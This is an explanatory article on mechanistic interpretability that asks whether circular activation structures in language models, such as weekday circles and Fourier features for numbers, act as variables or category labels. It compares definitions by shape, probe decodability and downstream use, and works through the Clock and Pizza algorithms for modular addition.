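# Does a Neural Network Encode a Variable or a Set of Properties? Downstream Use as the Criterion

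## Activations, circles and the layers that read them

Language models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Training sets billions of numerical weights, and nobody decides in advance what the network should compute with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network arrives at its output by studying its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. They have repeatedly found that when the input names a quantity, or something that comes in a fixed order, the activations often fall on a simple curve.

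Days of the week are a standard example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the seven days lie on a circle, in calendar order, in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Suppose a model with such a circle has to complete "Three days from Monday is". A later layer might rotate Monday's position on the circle by three sevenths of a full turn to reach Thursday. Or it might detect "Monday" and "three" and produce the answer the model learned for that pair in training. Both methods can start from the same circle and give the same answer.

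On the first route, the circle is a *variable encoding*. It encodes a quantity, here an angle, whose values stand in relations that matter, such as order, distance and sum. On the second, it is a *property encoding*. It marks which of seven separate categories applies, and later layers don't use the fact that Tuesday is next to Monday. Under the *use criterion*, an encoding counts as a variable only if later layers operate on the relations among its values. Rival definitions use shape or continuity instead. Which type of encoding weekdays have is far from obvious, since Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the points behave more like seven discrete states than like a continuous ring.

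### What a layer receives and what it adds

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token. Each layer updates these lists in turn. An *activation* is the list at one layer and one token position. Its numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of many dimensions, and "the weekdays lie on a circle" describes where the points for the weekdays fall in that space.

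The running list at each position is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in detail. Each layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, then adds its output back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original token's vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for many encodings at once. A weekday circle written by one layer stays in the stream for later layers to read unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

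Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of *attention heads*, which move information between token positions. A head scores the current and earlier positions and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then extracts information from those positions, mixes it according to the weights, and adds the result to the current position. The model needs this step for the weekday sentence because it produces its answer at the last word, and "Monday" appears earlier.

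The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. An *MLP neuron* multiplies every number in the stream by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant and passes the total through a nonlinearity. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream.

A *nonlinearity* is a function whose graph is not a straight line. The simplest common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without nonlinearities, a stack of MLP layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, and no neuron could have a nonzero output for one day of the week and zero for the other six.

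A *reader* is any later component (a head, a neuron or a whole layer) whose output depends on a given encoding. For example, a component reads a circle if its weights pick up the circle's coordinates and its output changes with them. The term is standard in the field and doesn't imply that the component understands anything.

### Directions and circles

Many researchers treat features, roughly the properties of the input that a network encodes, as directions in activation space. In an old example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. *How Many Features Can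 a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that are often made together. The first is that features are stored in the activation as a sum of directions, so that adding a direction changes behaviour. The second is that a reader can recover a feature with one linear step, as a neuron does when its weights select the feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat the idea that features are directions as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they count curved structures as features too.

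A single direction does not suit the days of the week. Number them from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and set them along a line, and Sunday ends up six steps from Monday although Monday follows it. Bending the line into a circle repairs this, at the price of a second coordinate. Day *n* then sits at the point

(cos(2π*n*/7), sin(2π*n*/7)).

Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, so the sine is needed to distinguish them. A curve or surface like this circle, along which the value of some quantity changes smoothly, is called a *feature manifold*.

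With coordinates in hand, the two routes to Thursday become simple arithmetic. Take the turn first. To move any point (*x*, *y*) on the circle forward by three days, a reader computes a new pair:

(−0.90*x* − 0.43*y*, 0.43*x* − 0.90*y*).

Rotating Monday's (1, 0) by three days gives (−0.90, 0.43), which is Thursday. The same 2×2 rotation matrix works for all seven days, and would also work for a point between two days. This step is linear as long as the rotation is always three days. If the number of days also comes from the prompt, the layers that read the circle have to combine two encoded quantities by something like multiplication, which requires a nonlinearity.

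The look-up can use a neuron with weights (1, 0), a constant of −0.8 and a ReLU. Monday yields 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Tuesday and Sunday yield 0.62 − 0.8, which is negative, so the ReLU returns zero, and the other four days fall lower still. The neuron therefore responds only to Monday, and the vector it adds to the stream can favour "Thursday". Seven such neurons, one per day, cover every question about which day comes three days later. They form a *category read-out*, a reader that detects which category is present and produces the answer stored for it.

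If the days are shuffled around the circle, the seven neurons still work once each has new weights, but the rotation gives the wrong days, and in general no choice of angle corrects this. So only the rotation depends on calendar order. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes the same ambiguity in terms of features. Each point on a circle defines a ray from the centre, and each ray can be interpreted as a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning, so a circle can look like one two-dimensional feature or a collection of one-dimensional ones.

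A network can also do the same computation with activations of a different shape. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that applying a linear transformation to a model's word vectors, and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives an identical model. If the transformation stretches one axis, a circle becomes an ellipse. Setting aside the normalisation steps in real transformers, every output stays the same because the weights that read the vectors have changed to match.

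### Periods, with the number 14

Weekdays repeat after seven. Numbers do not repeat, but parts of their notation do: the last digit comes round every ten, and even and odd alternate. A *Fourier feature* captures one such cycle. It is a sine and cosine pair that encodes a number *n* by its angle on a circle of period *T*:

(cos(2π*n*/*T*), sin(2π*n*/*T*)).

Increasing *n* by *T* completes a full turn, so a whole number's position depends only on its remainder after division by *T*. The results for 14 are as follows.

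| Period | Remainder of 14 | Angle | (cosine, sine) | Other numbers at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° | (1, 0) | all even numbers |
| 5 | 4 | 288° | (0.31, −0.95) | 4, 9, 19, 24 … |
| 10 | 4 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 4, 24, 34 … |
| 100 | 14 | 50.4° | (0.64, 0.77) | 114, 214 … |

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found strong cycles with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the way the language model GPT-J encodes numbers, and included a period of 100 in their own description of the encoding. Period 10 puts the last digit on a single circle, where a later layer can read it directly, although periods 2 and 5 together already determine that digit. For example, remainder 0 at period 2 and remainder 4 at period 5 fix the last digit as 4. Short periods also separate neighbouring numbers more widely. The numbers 14 and 15 lie on opposite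 sides of the circle at period 2 but only 3.6° apart at period 100, where a noisy activation could make them hard to distinguish. The long period is still needed because 14 and 24 coincide on all three of the shorter circles.

### Probes, patching and ablation

A *probe* is a simple model trained to predict a quantity or category from activations. Alain and Bengio introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) for linear classifiers that they trained separately on each layer, without affecting the network's own training. For the weekday circle, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the cosine and sine of the day named in the prompt.

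A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows that the information is present and that a model of the probe's kind can extract it. A probe's failure shows less, because the information may be present in a form the probe misses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses this limit of linear probes, and also that a very flexible probe may learn to compute the answer itself. Probing for circles requires extra care because there are so few targets. With six or more dimensions, a linear map with a constant can usually send seven points exactly to any seven targets, whether in calendar order or shuffled. To avoid this kind of overfitting, Engels and colleagues gave their probe only the five directions along which the activations varied most.

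A variable can be present in an activation without the network using it there. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count simple shapes. The network produces its answer from a summary token. By the middle layers, a linear probe could recover the count from this token with more than 90 percent accuracy. But replacing the token's activation at those layers with the one from an image with a different count did not change the answer. The replacement changed the answer only in the final layers. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the tokens covering the shapes, yet replacing those tokens' activations changed the answer.

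This kind of replacement is called *patching*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual form, in which the researcher overwrites some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and watches the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one activation from the first run into the second moves the answer towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information was elsewhere.

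The replacement can also come from a formula. Engels and colleagues calculated where another day should lie on the circle and wrote that point into the activation. They set everything outside the circle's plane to its average to remove any other trace of the original day. In early layers, this shifted the model's answers almost as much as swapping the whole activation.

The averaging step is a form of *ablation*, which means removing part of an activation, or replacing it with its average, to see how the network's performance changes. A drop shows that the network needed that part. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, a second copy of the information or another pathway may make up for the loss. Patching results also depend on the rest of the network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) showed that a component's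 measured effect includes its interactions with other components, so some components look more important than they are and others are missed.

Patching and ablation can show that downstream layers depend on the circle, but not necessarily how they use it. A downstream layer could compute "three days from Monday" by rotating the day's position on the circle or by looking up one of seven stored answers. Replacing Monday with Tuesday changes the answer from Thursday to Friday under either method, and removing the circle makes both fail. Distinguishing the two methods requires interventions for which they predict different outputs, or direct inspection of the downstream layers' weights.

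### Activations as memory

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a computer program without its source code. The network's weights correspond to the compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs it, and its activations to the contents of memory. A neuron or a direction in activation space corresponds to a variable stored in that memory. A reverse engineer has to find out which stretches of memory belong together and what each one stands for. Olah observes that in a line such as "y = x + 5", the meaning of *x* and *y* ultimately comes from how operations elsewhere in the program use them.

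The comparison explains why researchers look for variables, but it leaves open what type of variable they have found. Memory holds only bits. An instruction that adds treats the byte 01000001 as the number 65, while one that prints text treats it as the letter A. Similarly, a calendar program might store Monday as 0 and find the day three days later by adding 3 and taking the remainder after division by 7. Another program might store Monday as 0 purely as a label and use it to pick a row from a table. The stored value would be the same in both programs, and only the instructions that act on it would show whether it was used as a number or a label.

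In many programming languages, the programmer declares whether a value is a number or a label. A trained network contains no such declarations, so the only evidence is its weights and its behaviour under intervention. A stored value can also have more than one kind of use. A program can add to a byte in one line and compare it with a fixed label in the next. Similarly, a network could have one neuron that responds only to Monday and another group of neurons that rotates the whole circle. The same activation would then be a property encoding for the single neuron and a variable encoding for the group.

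## Three ways to define the encoding of a variable

Most published definitions of an encoded variable depend on the shape of the activations or on what a probe could extract from them. The use criterion depends instead on what later parts of the network do with the activations. To compare these definitions, let *h*(*v*) be the activation at some layer when the input has the value *v*, such as an angle, a date or a latitude.

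### Shape

Under a definition by shape, a network encodes a variable if *h* is continuous and one-to-one. Continuity means that a small change in *v* makes only a small change in *h*(*v*), so the activations for ordered values lie along an unbroken curve. One-to-one means that no two values have the same activation.

The idea goes back to a note by Chris Olah, edited by Adam Jermyn, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024. Work by Engels and colleagues on weekday circles had made Olah's team realise that its earlier account of linear representations merged two claims, that each feature has a single direction and that features combine linearly. Olah kept only the second, under which features' vectors add up and grow longer with intensity. A circle can meet both of these conditions. It can lie in a plane nearly at right angles to the directions of other features, and a change in intensity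 can move a point in or out along its ray. Moving around the circle can then change the meaning.

Olah also asked what makes a circle one feature rather than several one-dimensional features that occur together, and tentatively suggested continuity as a sign of a single feature. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous representation linking the two days. Olah was not confident that any of the note's definitions would last.

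Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) formalized the idea in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two. The distance between two years is their difference, and the distance between two dates is the shorter way round the calendar. Their main hypothesis is that a continuous, one-to-one map takes these values to directions in activation space. If so, an interval of values gives a curve that never crosses itself, and a circle of values gives a closed loop. They tested this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, where the order of the years along the curve matched calendar order with a rank correlation above 0.99.

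For weekdays the definition is weak. Any seven distinct points satisfy it, even in shuffled order, because continuity doesn't constrain separate values with nothing between them. The definition becomes informative only if the network also represents times between the days, as in Olah's midnight example, or if distances matter too. Modell and colleagues also hypothesise that, for nearby values, the cosine of the angle between two activations falls as the values move apart. A shuffled week would fail that test if neighbouring days counted as nearby.

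Engels and colleagues used a different definition, also based only on how the activations are distributed, to test whether a two-dimensional feature is really two simpler ones. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and a code with a separate axis for each breed of dog splits in the second. A circle does not split in either way, because its cosine and sine are usually both nonzero and are not independent, since knowing one narrows the other to at most two values.

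A shape in the activations may also come from the data and play no part in the computation. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a network that computes some function of two numbers, *x* and *y*. In the data, every pair lies on a complicated curve. The network treats *x* and *y* as unrelated, but the curve can still appear in its activations because they are transformations of the inputs. In another of the post's examples, the activations lie on a curve in ten dimensions, and later layers work with 100 separate directions that cover some parts of the curve finely and others coarsely. Although the curve is continuous, the later layers use it in a way that is closer to reading out categories.

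Such a mismatch may not be unusual. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) notes that networks often have to make discrete decisions about continuous inputs, as when they classify images.

### Decodability

A definition by decodability requires a successful probe instead of a curve. A network encodes a real-valued quantity *v* if there are a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* for which the prediction

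*v̂* = **w** · *h* + *b*

stays close to *v*. Researchers usually measure the fit by *R*², the share of the variation in *v* that the predictions account for. An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the probe does no better than guessing the average every time.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call a quantity that meets this condition a *value-coding feature*. They contrast it with a *presence-coding feature*, a discrete property such as "this token is the word cat" that a linear classifier can recover. The classifier has weights **w**ₖ and a constant *b*ₖ for each class *k*, and it picks the class with the highest score:

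*ŷ* = argmaxₖ (**w**ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ).

This formula allows the classes to have any arrangement in activation space. By contrast, several value-coding features together define a space with its own geometry, such as a map for two coordinates or a circle for a sine and cosine.

The two definitions overlap, and the weekday circle satisfies both. A classifier can pick out each day by using that day's coordinates as weights, like the neuron that responds only to Monday. A linear probe can read the cosine and sine exactly. But the probe's result depends on which quantity the researcher picks. If the target is the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the best linear probe on the same two coordinates reaches an *R*² of only 0.66, because the number drops from 6 to 0 where the circle closes.

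The overlap occurs in language models too. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) studied how Llama 2-7b represents the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books. The dates lie on a curve that approximately separates the decades, and linear probes can read continuous functions of time from it. Activations for places in the United States likewise carry coordinates and separate many of the states.

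Modell also proved that shape and linear decodability are closely tied. Under the paper's assumptions, the part of the activation that encodes a value *z* has the form

*φ*(*z*) = **u**₁*f*₁(*z*) + … + **u**_d*f*_d(*z*),

where the **u**'s are fixed directions and the *f*'s are the functions of *z* that a linear probe can best predict. On a circle these functions are a cosine and a sine. A curve that bends through more dimensions makes more functions linearly readable, including functions that are large for one stretch of values and small elsewhere. The same geometry can therefore suit a reader that needs the value and a reader that needs only a category. Neuroscientists have studied both kinds of read-out, but their theory linking geometry to performance originally covered only the separation of categories. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) extends it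 to continuous quantities.

A high *R*² can even come from a network that has no map. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from place names in the Llama-2 models. In the largest model, *R*² reached 0.91 for places around the world. They pointed out that a model might have only separate features such as "is in France" and "is in Japan". A probe could put every place at the centre of its country by adding up these features, each weighted by its country's coordinates, but the geography would then be in the probe's weights.

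To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. They measured the error for each place as the fraction of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so random guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for the countries left out. The probe put these countries in roughly the right direction on the map, but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence for real coordinates, since features for regions that cross national borders could also explain it.

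The spelling of a place name also carries some information about its location. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same coordinates from short sequences of letters in the names, without any language model. For places in the world and in the United States, spelling alone accounted for half to two-thirds of the probes' *R*². The probes recovered 63 to 77 percent of the variation that spelling left unexplained, so most of the rest reflects something beyond the names. For places in New York City, spelling reached an *R*² of 0.33, close to the 0.36 of the largest model's probe.

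A probe can also find a quantity at a layer where the quantity has no effect, as Huang and Chang did with counts of shapes. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports that a probe best reads a model's estimate of its conversation partner's expertise at layer 8, where the estimate has no causal effect, and that the estimate begins to influence the output only around layer 36. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the general point to Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information a probe had found and measured how much task performance fell. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the task depended on that information.

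### Cities on a map and numbers on a circle

In Prieto and colleagues' model of word statistics, the months form a circle because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same texts. Networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, also develop circles, although no two numbers occur together more often than any others in their training data. Prieto and colleagues introduced value-coding features to explain these circles. They argued that the networks need the sines and cosines for the calculation itself, and built two small networks to test this.

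One network learned to classify the direction of one US city from another as one of eight compass directions. For example, Seattle is north-west of Denver. The cities were the 1,000 most populous in the country. The network learned a vector, or *embedding*, for each city and passed the two cities' vectors through a layer of 200 ReLU neurons. It was not given the cities' coordinates, but learning them would help, because subtracting one city's coordinates from the other's gives the direction. Each pair of cities appeared only once in the training and test data combined, so memorising pairs would not help with the test.

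A linear probe trained on some of the embeddings then predicted the coordinates of unseen cities with an average *R*² of 0.98. This test is stricter than the definition of value-coding requires, since a probe that had only memorised an arbitrary vector for each city would fail on new ones. Holding out whole countries would be stricter still. Most of the held-out cities had neighbours in the probe's training data, so a code made of many small regions could also do well.

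The other network added two integers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after division by 113. It had a 100-dimensional embedding for each integer and three layers of 200 ReLU neurons. Prieto and colleagues projected the embeddings onto sine and cosine directions and found the expected circles. They then ablated the embeddings of both networks in two ways. One ablation kept only the value-coding directions and replaced everything else, more than 90 percent of the dimensions, with its average. The other removed only the value-coding directions.

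| What remains of the embeddings | Accuracy, city directions | Accuracy, modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.94% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.16% | 93.99% |
| Everything except the value-coding directions | 22.43% | 3.11% |

Random guessing among equally likely answers would score 12.5 percent on the city task and 0.9 percent on the addition task, so a few directions carry nearly everything the networks need. Prieto and colleagues took this as further evidence that value-coding features are the "units of computation" in these tasks, and concluded that such geometry arises for "functional reasons".

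These are claims about use, whereas the definition of a value-coding feature refers only to a probe. A sine that no later layer uses would still meet the definition. The ablations do show that later layers depend on the value-coding directions but, as with the weekday circle, they don't show how those layers use them. The map network could subtract coordinates, or it could have neurons that detect broad regions, such as "first city in the far north-west", each adding support for certain answers.

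High accuracy makes subtraction more plausible, because detecting regions works badly for cities close together. The weights could provide more direct evidence. If the network subtracts, each neuron's weights on the first city's coordinates should be roughly equal and opposite to its weights on the second city's.

Prieto and colleagues also propose telling the two kinds of structure apart by checking whether features that lie close together also tend to occur together in the data. This test concerns how a structure arose, which doesn't determine how the network uses it. For example, later layers could learn to rotate a circle of months that first arose from word statistics.

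### Use

A definition by use puts the reader into the formula. Let *F* be the function that a reader computes from the encodings of two values, *a* and *b*. The encoding works as a variable for this reader if

*F*(*h*(*a*), *h*(*b*)) = *G*(*a* ∘ *b*),

where ∘ is an operation on the values themselves, such as adding, subtracting or comparing, and *G* turns the result into the reader's output. For a reader that always moves a value by the same amount *c*, the condition is *F*(*h*(*v*)) = *h*(*v* + *c*). If *h* places values on a circle, *F* is then a rotation. If the map network subtracts coordinates, moving both cities one degree north leaves its answer unchanged, because the difference stays the same.

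The equation has to hold over a range of values, including values that did not occur in training. Without this condition the definition would exclude almost nothing, because any table of answers for a finite list of values matches some formula. For example, a table that gives the next day for each of the seven weekdays, numbered from 0 to 6, is the same function as adding 1 and taking the remainder after division by 7. Testing on new values distinguishes a reader that carries out the operation from one that has only stored its results. We can expect trained networks to satisfy the equation approximately and over a limited range, so an encoding may be a variable for some values and not for others.

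Besides its precedents in philosophy, the definition closely resembles a test used in interpretability research. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) starts from a simple algorithm that might explain a network's behaviour and matches each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network. The researcher then replaces that part's activation with the one it has on another input, and makes the corresponding change in the algorithm. If the network and the algorithm still give the same output, this supports the match. A representation that a probe can read but that has no effect on the output fails the test. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same kind of swap to score how well a method locates a variable.

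The Apollo Research post makes a similar point about categories. In its hypothetical example, activations for red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles could encode four separate properties, or a colour and a shape. If later layers read colour and shape independently, the post counts colour and shape as the model's features, even if a method that analyses only the activations finds four.

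Definitions by shape and decodability have a practical advantage, because a researcher can apply them to recorded activations without first finding the components that read them, which may be hard in a large model. These definitions are useful for finding candidate variables. To apply the use criterion, the researcher must then examine what later layers do with each candidate.

### Two readers of one circle

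The weekday circle is a simple example of the difference. The seven days are spaced 51.43° apart, from Monday at 0° to Sunday at 308.57°. Two readers must each produce the next day's point.

The rotating reader turns every input by 51.43°. The detecting reader has one detector for each day, which fires only if the cosine of the angle between the input and that day's point exceeds 0.95. When a detector fires, the reader outputs the stored point for the following day. If the input is exactly a weekday's point, the cosine is 1 for that day and at most 0.62 for any other, so only that day's detector fires. The two readers therefore agree on all seven days.

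They disagree at other angles:

| Input | Rotating reader | Detecting reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (Monday) | 51.43° | 51.43° |
| 10° | 61.43° | 51.43° |
| 25.71° (halfway from Monday to Tuesday) | 77.14° | no output |
| 51.43° (Tuesday) | 102.86° | 102.86° |
| 308.57° (Sunday) | 0° | 0° |

At 25.71° the cosine with both Monday and Tuesday is 0.901, below the threshold, so no detector fires. The rotating reader outputs 77.14°, halfway from Tuesday to Wednesday. If the input stands for midnight at the end of Monday, the output stands for midnight at the end of Tuesday, which is correct even though the input is not the angle of any weekday.

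The row for 10° also matters for ordinary inputs, because noise could shift Monday's activation by that much. The rotating reader passes the error on, while the detecting reader removes it and outputs Tuesday exactly. Lowering the threshold would close the gap at 25.71° but would not change the result at 10°. Other designs can make the two methods more alike, and some banks of graded detectors are rotations.

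An intervention can distinguish these two readers only if it writes in a point that no weekday produces, such as the one at 25.71°. The swaps used in causal abstraction can't distinguish them if every replacement comes from a real weekday.

Suppose each reader belongs to its own network, and the two networks are identical up to the reader. Under the definition by shape, both have the same seven points in calendar order. Seven points may or may not be enough to count as a continuous curve, but the answer must be the same for both networks. Under the definition by decodability, a probe recovers the cosine and sine with an *R*² of 1 in both, and a classifier names the day correctly in both. Only the definition by use distinguishes the networks, because it classifies the circle as a variable encoding in the network that rotates it and as a property encoding in the network that detects days.

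More careful measurements of shape or decodability would not change this. Testing a probe on new values, checking whether a feature is reducible, and correcting *R*² for what can be decoded from the input alone all depend only on the inputs and their activations, which are identical in the two networks. The networks differ only in *F*, which neither definition includes.

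## Adding angles: modular addition in small transformers

Prieto and colleagues' ablations showed that a network trained on modular addition depends on its circles, but not how it uses them. Other researchers studied networks small enough to analyze weight by weight and found two ways of adding that start from the same circle.

Clocks use modular addition. Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, because 8 + 6 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. The task suits this research because the rule is exact and the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, without digits or any hint of size. Any geometry among the numbers must therefore come from training on sums.

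Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 113. The input is *a*, *b* and an equals sign. The network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a *logit*, and outputs the answer with the highest score. The training set contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered these correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs, whose answers it could not have memorized, rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

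### The Clock algorithm

The trained network encodes each number with several Fourier features. On each circle, the number *a* sits at (cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*)), where *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers. To add *a* and *b*, the network needs the point at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*). It has only cosines and sines to work with, but two identities from school trigonometry are enough:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

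sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).

The last step compares this point with each candidate answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. For a given *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants, so the output weights can store them and the comparison is linear. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the method its usual name, the *Clock* algorithm, in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

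Take 8 + 6 modulo 12. Consecutive numbers are 30° apart, so 8 sits at 240°, or (−0.5, −0.866), and 6 sits at 180°, or (−1, 0). The identities give

cosine: (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5

sine: (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866.

This is the point at 60°, which represents 2. The answer, 2, gets a score of 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, each get 0.866, and 8, which is opposite 2 on the circle, gets −1.

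If 113 numbers shared one circle in their usual order, neighbours would be only 3.2° apart, and a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998 to the right answer's 1. Using several circles with different spacings widens this gap. On a circle of *frequency* *k*, consecutive numbers are *k*/113 of a turn apart. Nanda and colleagues' network relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total, and the numbers just above and below it each score about −2.

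If the network works this way, the weights that lead from its neurons to the answers should need only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that these ten directions reproduced the weights with an error under 0.55 percent of the weight matrix's overall magnitude. Cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the neurons' activations along these directions. Removing the ten directions from the activations made the network worse than random guessing. Keeping only those directions halved the original network's loss, the measure of error that training minimises.

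They also traced when the network began to use the circles. At successive points in training, they removed the five frequencies from the logits and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss fell for the first 1,400 passes, so the network was answering from memory. Over the next 8,000 passes it rose, although the intact network still answered the training pairs correctly. The network had therefore switched from recalling these answers to computing them from angles, with no change in its accuracy on them.

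The formula closely matches the neurons' outputs. Multiplying the coordinates of two separate points is one way to produce those outputs, but there is another.

### The Pizza algorithm

Attention lets a transformer multiply, because the attention weights and the information they scale both depend on the tokens. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights in one network so that every position counted equally, and its attention could then only add the two embeddings. The network still learned to add modulo 59 without errors, and it still placed the numbers on circles.

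Its method, which they named the *Pizza* algorithm, starts by averaging the two points. For 8 and 6 the average is (−0.75, −0.433), which lies inside the circle, at 210° and at a distance of 0.866 from the centre. The direction 210° is halfway between 180° and 240°. Doubling it gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is again 2. In general, the average is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

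The sum of the inputs determines the line on which the average lies, and their difference determines how far it is from the centre. Seven pairs add up to 2 modulo 12:

| Pair | Direction of the average | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 30° | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 30° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | none | 0 |
| 9 + 5 | 210° | 0.5 |
| 8 + 6 | 210° | 0.87 |
| 7 + 7 | 210° | 1 |

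All seven averages lie on one line through the centre. The line's two directions are 30° and 210°, and doubling either angle gives the direction 60°. Each of the other answers has its own line. The points closest to each line form two opposite wedges, like slices of a pizza.

Doubling an angle requires a nonlinearity, but the network doesn't have to multiply one input by the other. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). For the average of 8 and 6, this gives 0.75 − 0.433 = 0.317 in place of the cosine. The same calculation on axes rotated by 45° gives 0.612 in place of the sine. Together they give an angle of 62.6°, which is close enough to 60° for 2 to get the highest score.

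The Pizza score for an answer *c* on one circle is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The first factor is the distance from the circle's centre to the average of the two input points, and the second is the Clock score. The average is closer to the centre when the inputs are farther apart on the circle, so a Pizza network scores the correct answer above the others by a smaller margin for those inputs.

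### How the neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues' networks had many more neurons than this approximation needs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained what the neurons do together. They studied the fixed-attention design, again modulo 59, with 512 neurons. Each neuron belongs mainly to one circle and has a preferred direction on it. It responds most strongly when the average points that way and not at all when the average points away. The neuron's output weights favour the answers at twice the preferred angle. In the main network, this doubling held almost exactly, with an *R*² above 0.99 for the circle shown.

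Twelve such neurons, with preferred directions 30° apart, are enough to show the effect. The average of 8 and 6 points to 210°. The neuron at 210° responds with 0.866 and pushes the output towards 60°. Those at 180° and 240° respond with 0.75 each and push towards 0° and 120°. Those at 150° and 270° respond with 0.433 each and push towards 300° and 180°. The other seven are silent. If we add the five pushes as arrows, the parts perpendicular to the 60° direction cancel, and the total points to exactly 60°.

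With more and more neurons, the sum approaches an integral over all preferred directions:

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] · cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

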